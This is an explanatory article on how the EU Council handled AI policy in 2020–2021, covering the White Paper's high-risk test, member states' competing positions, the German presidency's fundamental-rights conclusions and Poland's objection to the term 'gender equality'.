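# The Council of the European Union and AI regulation, 2020–2021: the fundamental-rights conclusions and the first reading of the AI Act proposal

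## Council conclusions, presidency conclusions and EU laws: three kinds of text

The Council of the European Union (the Council) brings together ministers from the EU's member states and adopts EU laws with the European Parliament. In 2020 the member states' governments set out in several non-binding texts what they wanted from a future law on artificial intelligence (AI). One of these texts, on AI and fundamental rights, did not become an official Council position after Poland objected to the term "gender equality". Germany, which then chaired the Council, issued the text in its own name. In April 2021 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a regulation on AI, the AI Act, and national officials began to examine it.

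A single member state can stop the Council from adopting conclusions, which are not binding, but it cannot stop a regulation like the AI Act, which is binding throughout the EU. This difference explains much of what happened in 2020.

### The institutions and bodies

The Council is a different institution from the European Council, where the member states' heads of state or government meet. The European Council sets the EU's political direction and does not legislate. It also adopts conclusions, at every regular summit. According to the European Council, its President writes the first draft, the member states' ambassadors and European affairs ministers discuss it, and the leaders settle the remaining disputes and adopt the result by consensus. The Egmont Institute (2022), a Brussels think tank, traces the consensus rule to the early summits, which were informal and had no legal basis for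 majority votes. The Lisbon Treaty later confirmed the rule, with a few exceptions for institutional matters such as top appointments.

Member states take turns chairing the Council for six months each, and the state in the chair is called the presidency. Croatia held it in the first half of 2020, Germany in the second half, and Portugal in the first half of 2021. The presidency plans and chairs most meetings, at ministerial level and below, and suggests compromises when delegations (the representatives each member state sends) disagree. The *Handbook of the Presidency of the Council of the European Union* (2018), an internal guide from the Council's General Secretariat with no legal force, describes the presidency as neutral by definition and says it may favour neither its own preferences nor another state's. It acknowledges that proposing a compromise involves political choices. It also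 says that a presidency needs the agreement of the Council or of Coreper to express a position of the Council, particularly to another EU institution, a limit that mattered in 2020.

Coreper, the committee of the member states' ambassadors to the EU, prepares the Council's decisions. A working party of national officials examines each text first. Two working parties dealt with AI in these years. FREMP, the working party on fundamental rights, citizens' rights and free movement of persons, negotiated the 2020 text on AI and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. WP TELECOM, the Working Party on Telecommunications and Information Society, handled digital policy and later examined the AI Act proposal.

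### Council conclusions and presidency conclusions

Ministers use conclusions to state a political position without making law. According to the Council's guide for the public, *Conclusions and resolutions of the Council*, the EU Treaties do not define these texts, so they are not binding, though they can have legal effect. Ministers can, for instance, use conclusions to invite the Commission to present a legislative proposal.

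This was the most important use of conclusions for AI. With few exceptions, only the Commission can propose EU laws, so governments have no text to amend until it drafts one. Before then, they can try to get their views into conclusions that the Commission will read.

The Council adopts conclusions by consensus, meaning that no delegation objects. This seems to rest on practice more than on any written rule. The Treaties contain no procedure for adopting resolutions, a closely related form of political text, and EU Monitor's reference article *Council resolution* describes consensus as the apparent norm for them. A delegation that dislikes a text can let it through by staying silent, but any delegation, however small its country, can also hold up a long text over one word.

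When a delegation keeps objecting, the presidency can drop the text, keep negotiating, or publish it as presidency conclusions. Presidency conclusions express the position of the member state in the chair, and the Council as an institution takes no position, though the wording may be the same as in the failed draft. Germany published its text this way on 21 October 2020. In a cover note to the Council of the European Union's *Presidency conclusions* (2020), the German presidency explained that delegations had failed to reach consensus in Coreper, and that 26 of them supported the whole text or did not object to it.

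A count like that has political value. Commission officials drafting an AI law could see from it that nearly every government was willing to accept the text, but nobody could cite the text as the Council's view.

The European Council had faced the same problem three years earlier. In March 2017, 27 of its members supported a text, but it fell short of consensus for reasons unrelated to its substance. The European Council (2017) published it as conclusions by its President and warned that references to the European Council in the document did not imply a formal endorsement.

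### Regulations and the qualified majority

A regulation is a law that applies directly in every member state. The Commission proposes it, the Parliament and the Council can each amend it, and it becomes law only when both have adopted the same text. In the Council, ministers normally decide on it by qualified majority. About 80% of EU legislation passes this way, according to the Council's *Qualified majority*.

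The rule has two conditions, and a proposal must meet both:

- at least 55% of member states vote in favour, which in a union of 27 means 15 states;
- those states together have at least 65% of the EU's population.

An abstention counts as a vote against. At least four member states must vote against a proposal to block it. If only three do, the proposal passes even if the other 24 represent less than 65% of the EU's population. This blocking-minority rule limits the power of the largest states. Germany, France and Italy together have well over 35% of the population, so without it the three could block any law they disliked.

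A higher threshold, 72% of member states, applies when a proposal comes from neither the Commission nor the EU's High Representative for foreign affairs. The AI Act proposal came from the Commission, so the 55% threshold applied. The Council of the European Union decides by unanimity in a limited number of sensitive areas, where each state has a veto, but the AI Act did not fall within them.

One delegation out of 27 opposed the German text of October 2020, which was enough to deny it the status of Council conclusions. In a vote on a regulation, a lone opponent would have been three states short of a blocking minority. The comparison is not exact, because Germany's figure of 26 combines the delegations that supported the text with those that merely did not object. A delegation that stays silent helps a text reach consensus, whereas one that abstains in a qualified-majority vote counts with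 the opponents. Even so, a government that could block conclusions alone would need allies to block a regulation.

### The White Paper and the conclusions of June 2020

The governments were responding to the Commission's White Paper *On Artificial Intelligence – A European approach to excellence and trust*, presented on 19 February 2020. A white paper of this kind is a consultation document that comes before any draft law. The Commission wanted to encourage investment in AI and to set rules that would give people reason to trust it, with binding requirements mainly for applications it classed as "high-risk". In *Shaping Europe's digital future* (2020), a set of questions and answers published the same day, the Commission argued that Europe could set global standards for technology "while putting people first". The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body that represents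 employers, workers and civil society, also responded. Its opinion, *White paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), passed in July by 207 votes to none, with six abstentions.

In the Council, Croatia's presidency secured agreement on a reply without a public dispute. On 1 April 2020 it sent delegations a first version, the Council of the European Union's *Draft Council Conclusions on Shaping Europe's Digital Future* (2020). The draft covered all of digital policy, including cloud computing, mobile networks and digital taxation, and AI was one of many headings. Delegations had until 20 April to comment. Because the subject involved so many ministries, the presidency asked each delegation to collect the views of its colleagues in other working parties and send a single national response through WP TELECOM. Telecommunications ministers were to adopt the conclusions in Luxembourg on 5 June.

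The pandemic disrupted that last step. The ministers met by informal videoconference, where, as Agence Europe's *Council of EU takes note of renewed mandate on Competence Centre* reported, they could only hold a discussion. Coreper had already decided on 3 June to use a written procedure, in which delegations reply by email. The Council's secretariat opened the procedure on 5 June with a one-page notice, also headed *Draft Council Conclusions on Shaping Europe's Digital Future* (2020), which asked delegations to approve the text with a yes or no. A delegation with something to add had to send a separate statement. The procedure closed at 17:00 on 9 June, and the Council of the European Union announced that all delegations had agreed.

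Oleg Butković, the Croatian minister who presided, described the result mostly in terms of recovery from the pandemic. In the press release, the Council of the European Union's *Shaping Europe's digital future* (2020), he predicted that the digital transformation would help the economy recover and make growth greener and the EU less dependent on others.

The EU's Official Journal published the conclusions on 16 June; the Spanish edition lists them as the Council of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Consejo sobre la configuración del futuro digital de Europa* (2020). Paragraphs 19 to 24 concern AI. Ministers expected AI to make the economy more innovative and competitive and to help with health care, education, public safety and climate change, and they backed its rapid use against COVID-19. But they warned that biased and opaque decisions could damage people's well-being, dignity or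 fundamental rights, and so reproduce stereotypes and inequalities. Their examples of these rights included non-discrimination, privacy, data protection and gender equality, a term that did not delay the conclusions in June. They also mentioned misuse by criminals and for disinformation.

The Council wanted appropriate safeguards where fundamental rights are at stake. It asked for a careful assessment of the ethical, social and legal questions, so that it would be clear what any new rules covered and when they applied. It supported addressing risks early, while developers are still building and testing a system, and singled out facial recognition and other uses of biometric data for particular attention.

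In paragraph 23, ministers asked the Commission for concrete proposals that took existing law into account, strengthened trust and protected safety while encouraging innovation. They wanted the proposals to include a voluntary labelling scheme. In paragraph 24, they asked the Commission to evaluate the Coordinated Plan on AI, a joint programme of the Commission and the member states, once the White Paper consultation was over.

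Much of this was new since April. The first draft had two paragraphs on AI, and on rights it went little further than data protection and a general reference to "fundamental EU values and citizens' rights". Negotiators later added dignity, non-discrimination, gender equality and the passage on facial recognition.

In April the Croatian presidency had proposed asking for "a risk-based, proportionate and where necessary regulatory approach", and the adopted conclusions kept this central demand in nearly the same words. It committed the governments to rather little, because they did not have to agree which uses of AI were risky enough to regulate, or whether a new law was necessary at all. A government that wanted strict rules and one that wanted hardly any could both accept it, which may be part of the reason all 27 did.

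### Timeline, February 2020 to June 2021

- 19 February 2020: The Commission presents its White Paper on AI.
- 9 June 2020: All delegations approve the Council conclusions "Shaping Europe's digital future".
- 1 July 2020: Germany takes over the presidency from Croatia.
- 14 July 2020: FREMP holds a first exchange of views on the scope of that year's conclusions on the Charter.
- 2 and 15 September 2020: National experts in FREMP discuss the German draft on AI and the Charter by videoconference.
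- 1–2 October 2020: The European Council asks the Commission for a clear, objective definition of high-risk AI systems.
- 5 and 7 October 2020: Coreper discusses the German draft twice and fails to reach consensus.
- 9 October 2020: The presidency tells justice ministers that it will keep working on the text.
- 21 October 2020: Germany issues the text as presidency conclusions.
- 1 January 2021: Portugal takes over the presidency.
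- 21 April 2021: The European Commission presents the AI Act proposal together with a revised coordinated plan on AI.
- 30 June 2021: Portugal's presidency ends, with WP TELECOM still examining the proposal.

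## Fundamental rights and high risk: what governments asked for in 2020

The conclusions of June 2020 left open which uses of AI a future law should cover and how it should protect people's rights, and governments took up these questions in separate texts. Germany's presidency centred its text of 21 October on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The text addressed AI in general and did not use the term "high-risk". The EU's heads of state or government, and a group of 14 member states, focused on "high-risk" AI, the category to which the Commission wanted to limit most new obligations.

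### Fundamental rights in the October text

The Charter lists rights that the EU must respect, and that member states must respect when they implement EU law. These rights include privacy, data protection, freedom of expression, non-discrimination and a fair trial. They mostly apply to companies through ordinary legislation, such as the EU's data protection and equal-treatment rules.

In the text that the Council of the European Union sent to delegations on 21 October, the presidency arranged most of its guidance under the Charter's six headings: dignity, freedoms, equality, solidarity, citizens' rights and justice. Paragraph 5 names five features of AI that can put rights at risk: opacity, complexity, bias, some unpredictability and partly autonomous behaviour. The White Paper had explained that such features can make existing rights hard to enforce. A job applicant rejected by a system,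 for example, already has a legal right not to suffer discrimination, but that right gives little protection in practice if neither the applicant nor the authority that enforces the law can find out how the system reached its result.

Some uses of AI restrict a right openly, as when police collect personal data to find a suspect. For these, paragraph 10 repeats the test in Article 52(1) of the Charter. A restriction is lawful only if:

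- a law provides for it;
- it leaves the essence of the right intact;
- it genuinely serves a general interest that the EU recognises, or protects the rights and freedoms of others;
- it is necessary and proportionate.

This test already bound the member states whenever they implemented EU law, so repeating it created no new duty. The presidency was confirming that the standard for AI would be no looser than for other technology. In the same paragraph, it called for equal protection in the digital and the physical world.

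Paragraph 11 presents human oversight and transparency as ways to keep opaque systems within the law. The White Paper had given examples of several forms of oversight. An official might have to approve a refusal of social security benefits before it takes effect, while a bank employee might review an automated refusal of a credit card afterwards. A passenger might be able to stop a driverless car, or its designers might program it to stop in poor visibility. The presidency supported requirements on documentation, testing and accountability, but did not say which form of oversight any particular use needed.

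The presidency accepted in paragraph 21 that a system with predefined rules and accurate data could decide more fairly than a person, but it also warned that AI can perpetuate and amplify discrimination. Many systems learn from examples, called training data, and one that learns mainly from data about men may work less well for women. In paragraph 22, the presidency therefore required accurate and adequate data and asked developers to deal with possible biases, with some flexibility for research. Accuracy alone would not be enough, because data that reflects existing inequalities can carry them forward, as Germany's federal government had pointed out in its reply to the White Paper.

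Paragraph 27 covers the courts. AI might make legal information easier to find and shorten proceedings, but a biased algorithm in a courtroom threatens the presumption of innocence and the right of defence. The presidency wanted effective legal remedies and insisted that people must still be able to access the justice system without digital tools.

In paragraph 28, the presidency asked that the coming law as a whole give people more reason to trust AI, weigh competing interests fairly and not hold back research or innovation. It did not rank these aims, so a company worried about costs and a campaigner worried about discrimination could both quote the paragraph.

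### Facial recognition

Governments would have found it hardest to stay general about facial recognition. EU data protection law already prohibited identifying people by their biometric data in principle, with exceptions, for instance for a substantial public interest. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, and the other members of the European Digital Rights network (EDRi) wanted to go further and ban the capture and processing of biometric data in publicly accessible spaces. According to Agence Europe's *Margrethe Vestager and Thierry Breton give a taste of their plans*, a leaked paper from December 2019 showed that the Commission had considered a milder step, a temporary moratorium, but as part of an option it thought less suitable. In the White Paper, the Commission proposed a public debate instead.

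In paragraph 18, the German presidency acknowledged the risks of mass surveillance and facial recognition for free expression, assembly and democratic participation, and noted the discussion about bans without taking a side. If governments were to use such systems, it wanted "clear legal requirements" first, and effective remedies for the people affected.

If police want to scan every face in a city square to find one suspect, part of the Article 52(1) test is easy to meet, because Parliament can pass a law and catching criminals is a recognised general interest. The rest is disputed. Supporters of a ban hold that scanning everyone is disproportionate whatever the purpose, while a government that wants the technology can answer that proportionality depends on the crime, the place and the safeguards. The October text does not settle this dispute. It does rule out police trying the technology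 before a law permits it, but only as guidance.

The promise of remedies is also weaker than it looks. In *Attention EU regulators*, published on Access Now's website that October, Sarah Chander and Ella Jakubowska of EDRi asked how someone who stays away from a protest because of live facial recognition would quantify the loss of freedom. A court can more easily compensate people for a wrongful arrest than for deciding not to join a demonstration.

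The presidency took this wording almost unchanged from the German government's reply to the White Paper, which had said that the debate on whether to use such systems at all was still going on and that clear legal requirements had to come first. Although a presidency is supposed to be neutral, others could easily accept the sentence because it left the main question open. The text omitted Germany's suggestion to also examine rules for the sale of systems that consumers could run on their own phones. Germany had noted that data protection law limits only the use of these systems.

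### What changed between August and October

The presidency's first draft, *2020 Council Conclusions on the Charter of Fundamental Rights* (Council of the European Union, 2020), dates from 27 August. By October the wording was firmer in most places.

| Subject | Draft of 27 August | Text of 21 October |
|---|---|---|
| Features of AI to address | Opacity, complexity, unpredictability, partly autonomous behaviour | The same four and bias |
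| Human oversight and transparency | "can help" to avoid adverse effects | "an essential element" in making systems comply with the law |
| Requirements the Commission should develop | For human oversight | "proportionate and evidence-based", for oversight and transparency |
| Restrictions on rights | AI must not "disproportionately interfere" with freedoms | The full Article 52(1) test |
| Training data | Should be "fit for purpose" | Must be "accurate and adequate for their purpose" |
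| Competing interests | "intelligently balance" | "strike a fair balance" |

Adding bias to the list mattered because the other four features describe how hard a system is to understand or control, and a simple, fully transparent system can still discriminate. Oversight likewise went from being a useful precaution to a condition of legality.

By contrast, a government could use the words "proportionate and evidence-based" to resist a requirement, arguing that it cost too much or that nobody had shown the harm it was meant to prevent. The same paragraph may have satisfied both delegations that wanted more protection and those that feared heavy rules, at least in part, but the two versions do not show who asked for which change.

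The text on policing changed in smaller ways. The August draft suggested that AI could "improve" the results of police work and listed "mass data analysis" among the promising areas. The October version replaced "improve" with the weaker "facilitate" and cut "mass" from "mass data analysis". In paragraph 18, it changed "surveillance technology" to "mass surveillance technology".

In *German Council Presidency Conclusion on Fundamental Rights and AI*, published in the legal journal *eucrim*, Thomas Wahl (2020) judged that the final text largely followed the White Paper. He is right about the general approach, but the description fits the August draft better. The August draft took its four features and its sentence on human oversight almost word for word from the White Paper. The final text is further from the Commission's wording, and it would have been the Council's position if Poland had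 not objected to a term unrelated to these changes.

### The White Paper's test for high risk

The Commission wanted to reserve new obligations for high-risk applications, so that a spam filter would not face the same paperwork as a system that helps to diagnose cancer. High-risk applications would have to meet requirements on training data, record-keeping, information for users, accuracy and human oversight. All other AI would remain subject to existing law, and its providers could apply for a voluntary quality label.

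Under the White Paper, an application counted as high-risk if it met two conditions. First, it had to belong to a sector where significant risks were likely, such as health care, transport, energy or parts of the public sector. The law would list these sectors exhaustively. Second, the particular use had to be likely to create significant risks. A system that schedules hospital appointments would meet the first condition but normally not the second, so the new rules would not apply to it.

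The Commission then added exceptions. It would always treat two uses of AI as high-risk: recruitment and remote biometric identification, which includes facial recognition in public places. Neither use is limited to particular sectors; nearly every employer recruits, for example.

AlgorithmWatch's *EU Commission publishes white paper on AI regulation 20 days before schedule* called the definition of high risk slightly tautological, because it referred to "significant risks" in sectors where one can expect significant risks. The federation of German consumer organisations, vzbv (2020), objected that the list of sectors would leave out harmful uses in insurance, online shopping and digital assistants. It also wanted several levels of risk, each with its own obligations, instead of an all-or-nothing classification. In July the European Economic and Social Committee also recommended revising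 the definition, as reported in Agence Europe's *EESC recommends that definition of risk related to artificial intelligence be reviewed*.

On 30 June, Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's executive vice-president for digital policy, acknowledged that the line between high-risk systems and others was not easy to draw, according to MLex's *AI consultation yet to find 'silver bullet' to discern high-risk applications* (2020). By then, nearly 1,200 people and organisations had answered the consultation.

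### Germany's reply: more levels of risk

Germany agreed with a risk-based approach but thought the Commission's version left too much unregulated. Global Government Forum's *Germany urges tightening of draft European AI regs* (2020) reported Germany's reply on 1 July, the day the country took over the Council presidency.

The Commission had admitted in its White Paper that existing laws did not cover some of the dangers of AI, so the German government questioned whether those laws were enough for every application just below the high-risk threshold. Germany proposed a scale with more than two levels, which the Commission and the member states would develop together. They would grade each use by the severity and probability of possible damage to life and health, property, democratic processes, the environment and people's ability to take part in society. Applications that could do no harm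 would face no specific controls.

Germany also argued that if the Commission needed exceptions for recruitment and biometric identification, it should reconsider the requirement that both sector and use be risky, and perhaps widen it. Germany suggested a register of high-risk systems, a duty to report accidents and incidents, and an examination of whether to ban certain applications outright.

Germany was less strict on the state's security agencies. It expected that almost all their AI would count as high-risk and that the register and reporting duties would burden them heavily, so it proposed a central body to keep the register for them. It also wanted the Commission to consider exemptions for research and development.

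### "Clear" and "objective": the leaders' request

At their summit on 1 and 2 October, the heads of state or government asked the Commission for more investment in AI, better coordination between research centres and "a clear, objective definition of high-risk Artificial Intelligence systems" (European Council, 2020, point 13).

The leaders offered no criteria of their own. Their request suited governments with quite different aims, because companies can plan more easily when they know in advance whether a system falls under the rules, regulators can enforce a clear rule more easily, and a clear, objective definition can still cover most AI or hardly any. The German presidency's text of 21 October repeats a long passage on digital sovereignty from the same summit conclusions but leaves out the request about high risk.

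### The paper of the 14 states

On 8 October *Politico* reported on a joint paper, initiated by Denmark, in which 14 governments warned the Commission against over-regulating AI. The preparations went back at least to June, when ten of the 14, including Poland, signed a declaration as members of the D9+, an informal group of digitally advanced member states. The D9+ (2020) announced in it that they would seek a joint position with other governments. France, Latvia, Portugal and Spain joined them for the October paper. Germany did not sign either text.

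The number of signatories gave the paper some weight. Passing a regulation required 15 member states and only 13 had not signed, so any majority would need at least two of the 14 signatories, though they had not promised to vote together. Most signatories were ministers or state secretaries for business, trade or digital policy, whereas the presidency's text on the Charter came out of a working party on fundamental rights. A government could support both texts without its officials having settled how the two related to each other.

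*Innovative and Trustworthy AI*, a paper by Denmark and 13 other EU member states, partly shares Germany's criticism of the White Paper. The signatories also argued that sector and application alone could not determine whether a risk was serious, and wanted to consider the possible impact and its probability. But they feared that the Commission's test would classify too much AI as high-risk. They also argued that a fixed list would reflect the sectors where companies had developed AI so far and would become outdated. They thought high-risk AI should be "the exception rather than the rule".

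Germany therefore wanted to use severity and probability to sort AI into more levels, some with obligations below the high-risk threshold, while the 14 wanted to use them to keep systems out of the high-risk category. The White Paper had already mentioned the likelihood of risks and their impact on people, so the disagreement was mostly about where to set the threshold and what should happen below it. Neither side proposed a number or a method of calculation. Engineers can often estimate the severity and probability of physical accidents from past failures. It is much less obvious how to estimate the probability of a loss of dignity, or compare its severity with that of a broken leg.

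Below the threshold, the 14 preferred "soft law", meaning self-regulation, technical standards and voluntary labels. A label would show customers which systems were trustworthy and reward companies that did more than the law required. Germany also supported labels, but wanted them to expire unless renewed and to carry enforceable penalties for misuse. The 14 also accepted a legal framework for risks that existing laws failed to address, provided it did not duplicate existing requirements.

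### The case against sorting by risk

In their response to the 14 governments, Chander and Jakubowska agreed that an objective method was essential but objected to judging it by how few systems it classified as high-risk. They argued that the purpose of identifying risks was to protect people's rights, and that making things easier for companies was no substitute.

Access Now and EDRi's larger objection was to the burden of proof. Under existing law, a person who suspects that an AI system has violated their rights must usually show how, which is difficult when the system is opaque. The two organisations instead wanted whoever develops or deploys a system, in business or government, to show through an impact assessment that it respects human rights. The assessment would be mandatory for all AI and open to the public, and the people affected could challenge it. Some uses would be illegal whatever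 the assessment found.

This avoids a weakness of the risk-based approach, in which systems are classified by risk before anyone has examined them closely. A system wrongly classified as low-risk might never be properly examined. But developers would have to assess even a spam filter or a tool that predicts when a machine needs oil, and authorities would have to find the dangerous systems among many harmless ones. Germany's scale had no special controls at the lowest level, in an attempt to avoid this. The activists had a stronger case against soft law, because a company whose profits depend on intrusive surveillance has little reason to apply for a voluntary label.

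### The Commission gives up the sector condition

On 27 October Vestager told two committees of the European Parliament that the Commission no longer intended to use both conditions. Instead, it would identify high-risk applications by their use alone, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Commission is abandoning idea of cumulative criteria* (2020). The European Parliament's *Procès-verbal* (2020) records her exchange with the special committee on AI that afternoon.

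The change addressed vzbv and Germany's complaint about risky uses outside the listed sectors. Recruitment software, for example, would no longer need an exception. The change did not address their other complaint, that two categories for AI were too few.

The result was mixed for the 14 governments. They had criticised reliance on sectors, but requiring the condition on use alone, rather than both conditions, could only enlarge the high-risk category unless the Commission also became stricter about which uses counted. That depended on the list of uses, which the Commission did not publish until April 2021.

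## "Gender equality" or "equality between women and men": Poland's objection

Poland's objection to the words "gender equality" kept the October text from becoming Council conclusions. The words appeared in a sentence about cooperation with the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. Poland wanted EU texts to refer to "equality between women and men" instead. In its cover note, the German presidency stressed that all delegations agreed on the core of the document.

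### Where EU texts use each expression

The EU's founding treaties and the Charter, which lawyers call primary law, use the phrase "equality between women and men", while "gender equality" is common in lower-ranking texts.

| Text | Wording | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty on European Union, Articles 2 and 3(3); Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, Article 8; Charter, Article 23 | Equality between women and men | Primary law |
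| Directive 2006/54 on employment, title | Equal treatment of men and women | Binding legislation |
| The same directive, Article 20 and the heading of Article 29 | "European Institute for Gender Equality"; "Gender mainstreaming" | Binding legislation |
| Commission's equality strategy for 2020–2025 and White Paper on AI | Gender equality | Not binding |
| Council conclusions of June 2020 (digital policy) and July 2020 (cooperation with the Council of Europe) | Gender equality | Not binding |

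EU documents often use "gender equality" and "equality between women and men" as synonyms. The draft conclusions in the Council of the EU's *Gender-Equal Economies in the EU* (2019), for example, open by calling equality between women and men a fundamental principle of the EU. But many people use "sex" for the biological difference between women and men, and "gender" for the roles that a society attaches to it. Someone who reads "gender" this way might think a commitment to gender equality also covers transgender people.

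### Poland's argument

Konrad Szymański, Poland's minister for EU affairs, explained the objection in November 2020 in a one-page letter to Adam Bodnar, the country's ombudsman. Szymański (2020) argued as follows:

1. Neither the Treaties nor the Charter use the word "gender". They refer to equality between women and men.
2. The meaning of "gender equality" is unclear. Without a definition that all member states understand in the same way, it may change over time and cause further problems.
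3. EU documents should rest on the terms of primary law.
4. Paragraph 2 of the conclusions should therefore not contain "gender equality".

The first premise is correct for the English texts, and Bodnar did not dispute it. The third is more doubtful. The Treaties do not mention artificial intelligence, yet Poland was willing for the Council to adopt conclusions about it. Szymański could have answered that the Treaties offer no other name for AI but already have a term for equality. His rule would then be narrower, requiring the Council to use the term in primary law only where one exists. That is a reasonable preference for a drafter, but nothing in his letter shows that the Council was obliged to follow it.

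The second premise probably mattered most politically. Szymański did not say what the term might come to mean. According to a news report in the CIMPLE database about a later dispute at an EU social summit, the governments in Warsaw and Budapest saw "gender" as ideologically loaded and as an opening for LGBT rights. A Polish official quoted in the report cited only the need for legal clarity. Poland's ambassador to the EU, Andrzej Sadoś, likewise told Research Professional News that his government supported equality but that EU law defined "gender" poorly.

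Evelyn Regner, who chaired the European Parliament's committee on women's rights, did not accept this explanation. She accused the Polish government of using it to gradually weaken the rights of women and sexual minorities, according to Research Professional News' *Women’s rights committee chair condemns Polish government’s opposition to gender references*.

### The replies from Bodnar and the other governments

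Bodnar, who also served as Poland's independent equality body, had written to Szymański on 5 November to ask for an explanation. Bodnar (2020) argued that "gender equality" already had a clear meaning in EU law, the same as "equality between women and men", and that Poland had accepted it.

Much of his evidence came from Directive 2006/54. Poland had implemented the directive through its Labour Code and a 2010 law on equal treatment, and he wrote that these had brought the terms into Polish law in the same sense. The directive is weaker evidence than he suggested, because both of his examples are labels, one the name of an agency and the other the heading of an article. The directive's title refers to men and women.

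Bodnar also cited six judgments of the EU's Court of Justice and pointed out that the Court had never found a law using "gender" to be incompatible with the Treaties. The earliest, from 1996, concerned an employee dismissed over gender reassignment, and the Court held that the ban on sex discrimination protected her. The word the Court interpreted broadly was "sex", so although Szymański could have cited the case as proof that meanings expand, keeping to the traditional term would not have prevented that expansion.

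His most awkward point for the government was that Poland had raised no reservation about the term "gender equality" in its official response to the Commission's White Paper on AI, which used the term.

Bodnar went further and cited the duty of loyal cooperation, under which member states must not endanger the EU's aims. Withholding consent from a non-binding text hardly seems to breach that duty. Szymański replied by restating the Polish position without addressing any of these points.

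According to the presidency's cover note, the other governments opposed deleting the term mainly because recent EU documents commonly used it, including the Council conclusions of June and July, both of which Poland had let through. Poland's objection was therefore inconsistent, but this does not answer its complaint about clarity, because a term can be common and still lack an agreed definition.

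If the two expressions were synonyms, adopting Poland's wording would have made no legal difference to either side. Both sides seem to have cared about the precedent. A government that got the term removed here could cite the removal next time, as the others were now citing June and July.

### The negotiation, July to October 2020

FREMP first discussed the scope of the conclusions on 14 July. National experts then went through the German presidency's drafts by videoconference on 2 and 15 September, and the presidency circulated a revised version on 24 September.

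By then Poland was also holding up a second text from the German presidency, on digital technology in the courts. The draft urged governments to use more digital tools in legal proceedings but said that a human must always make the court's decision. One paragraph, which warned that AI in the justice system could reinforce existing discrimination, contained the words "gender equality". According to Agence Europe's *Uncertainty in EU Council on conclusions on digitalisation of judicial systems*, Poland asked to replace them with "equality between women and men", citing Article 23 of the Charter. Other governments wanted to keep the original wording, and the presidency risked having to issue this text in its own name too.

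The ambassadors in Coreper took up both texts on 5 October and postponed them. The Council of the EU's *Summary Record Permanent Representatives Committee* (2020) shows that on 7 October they agreed on the courts text but again postponed the one on AI and the Charter.

Justice ministers met by videoconference on 9 October and backed the courts text. Fontana reported in *Agreement in EU Council on conclusions for digitisation of judicial systems* that negotiators had rescued it by deleting "gender equality" altogether. Since the ambassadors had agreed on a text two days earlier, they may have made the deletion then. Coreper approved the final version the same day.

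The ministers did not debate the text on AI and the Charter. The presidency described the text's status and said it would keep talking to individual delegations. These talks failed, and at Coreper on 21 October the presidency announced it would issue presidency conclusions. Agence Europe's *Adoption of EU Council Presidency conclusions on Charter of Fundamental Rights* counted all 26 delegations that "supported, or did not object to" the text as supporters, and said the ambassadors had approved the presidency conclusions. The Council of the EU's *Summary Record Permanent Representatives Committee* (2020) for that day mentions only an exchange of views and the presidency's announcement.

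Why deletion worked for one text but not the other is unclear. The disputed sentence in the text on AI and the Charter was a promise to cooperate on "gender equality and women's rights", and it would have made sense with "women's rights" alone. Perhaps the other governments were willing to give way once but not twice in a month, or thought the term mattered more in a document about fundamental rights.

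### How little text was left to dispute

The phrase "gender equality" occurs twice in the final English version, once in the sentence in paragraph 2 and once in paragraph 21, in the title of an opinion on AI by an advisory committee to the Commission. Poland had representatives on that committee. Szymański's letter objected only to paragraph 2.

Earlier versions had gone further. The August draft contained "gender" once, in a list of problems that the pandemic had brought to the fore, and did not mention the Istanbul Convention, the Council of Europe's treaty on violence against women. The Council of the EU's *Conclusions on the Charter of Fundamental Rights* (2020), the version of 24 September, is a mark-up with old and new wording side by side. A comparison with the October text shows what negotiators removed:

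- "Gender-based" violence became "domestic violence".
- "Gender equality is of particular concern" became "Equality is of particular concern".
- A commitment to the EU's accession to the Istanbul Convention disappeared, leaving a statement that 21 member states had ratified and were implementing it.

The September mark-up already contained the replacement wording for all three, so negotiators had probably made these changes before the text reached Coreper. The drafts do not show who asked for the changes, but all of them brought the text closer to Poland's position. Negotiators also dropped a commitment in the same mark-up to "equality between men and women", nearly the exact phrase Poland preferred, and the final text kept the term Poland opposed.

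The dispute also depended on the English language. Paragraph 2 of the French version, the Council of the EU's *Conclusions de la présidence* (2020), reads "égalité entre les femmes et les hommes", the wording Poland wanted, and the cover note specifies that the objection concerned the English text. Polish has one word, *płeć*, for both "sex" and "gender", so the cover note in the Council of the EU's *Konkluzje prezydencji* (2020) reports the objection that the Treaties do not use *płeć*. Read literally, this is false, because the Polish text of the Treaties uses that word where it prohibits sex discrimination.

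When the presidency took over the text, it also had to change the subject of verbs such as "emphasises", "welcomes" and "invites" from "the Council" in the September draft to "we" in October. The introduction had used "we" since August, so the change looks natural, but it is unclear whether "we" means Germany, the 26 delegations or all the governments.

### Twenty-six to one

Because the conclusions required consensus, Poland's objection was enough to block them. If the same text had been a regulation subject to a qualified majority vote, the other 26 delegations could easily have approved it, since they represented 96% of the member states and about 91% of the EU's population. Up to 11 of them could have abstained, provided that the remaining 15 represented enough people.

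Both voting rules affected Poland at one meeting of justice and home affairs ministers in June 2023. Notes from Poland (2023) reported that the Polish government vetoed conclusions on the safety of LGBT people, which Hungary also opposed. Poland also opposed a draft directive on violence against women, partly because of the word "gender", but the directive needed only a qualified majority, and the other ministers approved it.

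### When Poland accepted the term

A government that dislikes a word in a text can accept the text and attach a statement explaining how it will interpret the word. Poland did so in the same weeks as the dispute over AI. In the Council of the EU's *Human Rights, Participation and Well-Being of Older Persons* (2020), dated 29 September, Poland declared that it would read "gender equality" in those conclusions as equality between women and men. Slovakia added a similar statement. In early October, Poland used almost the same sentence when it accepted a decision on cooperation between public employment services.

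Poland alone could not have stopped the employment decision, because it was EU legislation. But it could have blocked the conclusions on older persons, which were also about rights and digital technology, and chose not to. Poland therefore tolerated the term in at least some Council texts, which makes it harder to explain the October veto by a concern for legal clarity alone.

The Istanbul Convention may explain the difference. Paragraph 2 mentions it in the same sentence as gender equality, and Poland's government had suggested that it might withdraw from the treaty. But Poland had also objected to the text on the courts, where the term appeared in a warning about AI and discrimination. Alternatively, different ministries may have taken different positions, since the older persons text came through the employment ministers and the other two through the justice ministers.

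### Similar disputes before and since

Poland had already blocked that year's conclusions on the Charter in October 2018, and those too became presidency conclusions. Agence Europe called this unprecedented, because the Council generally adopted such conclusions without much difficulty.

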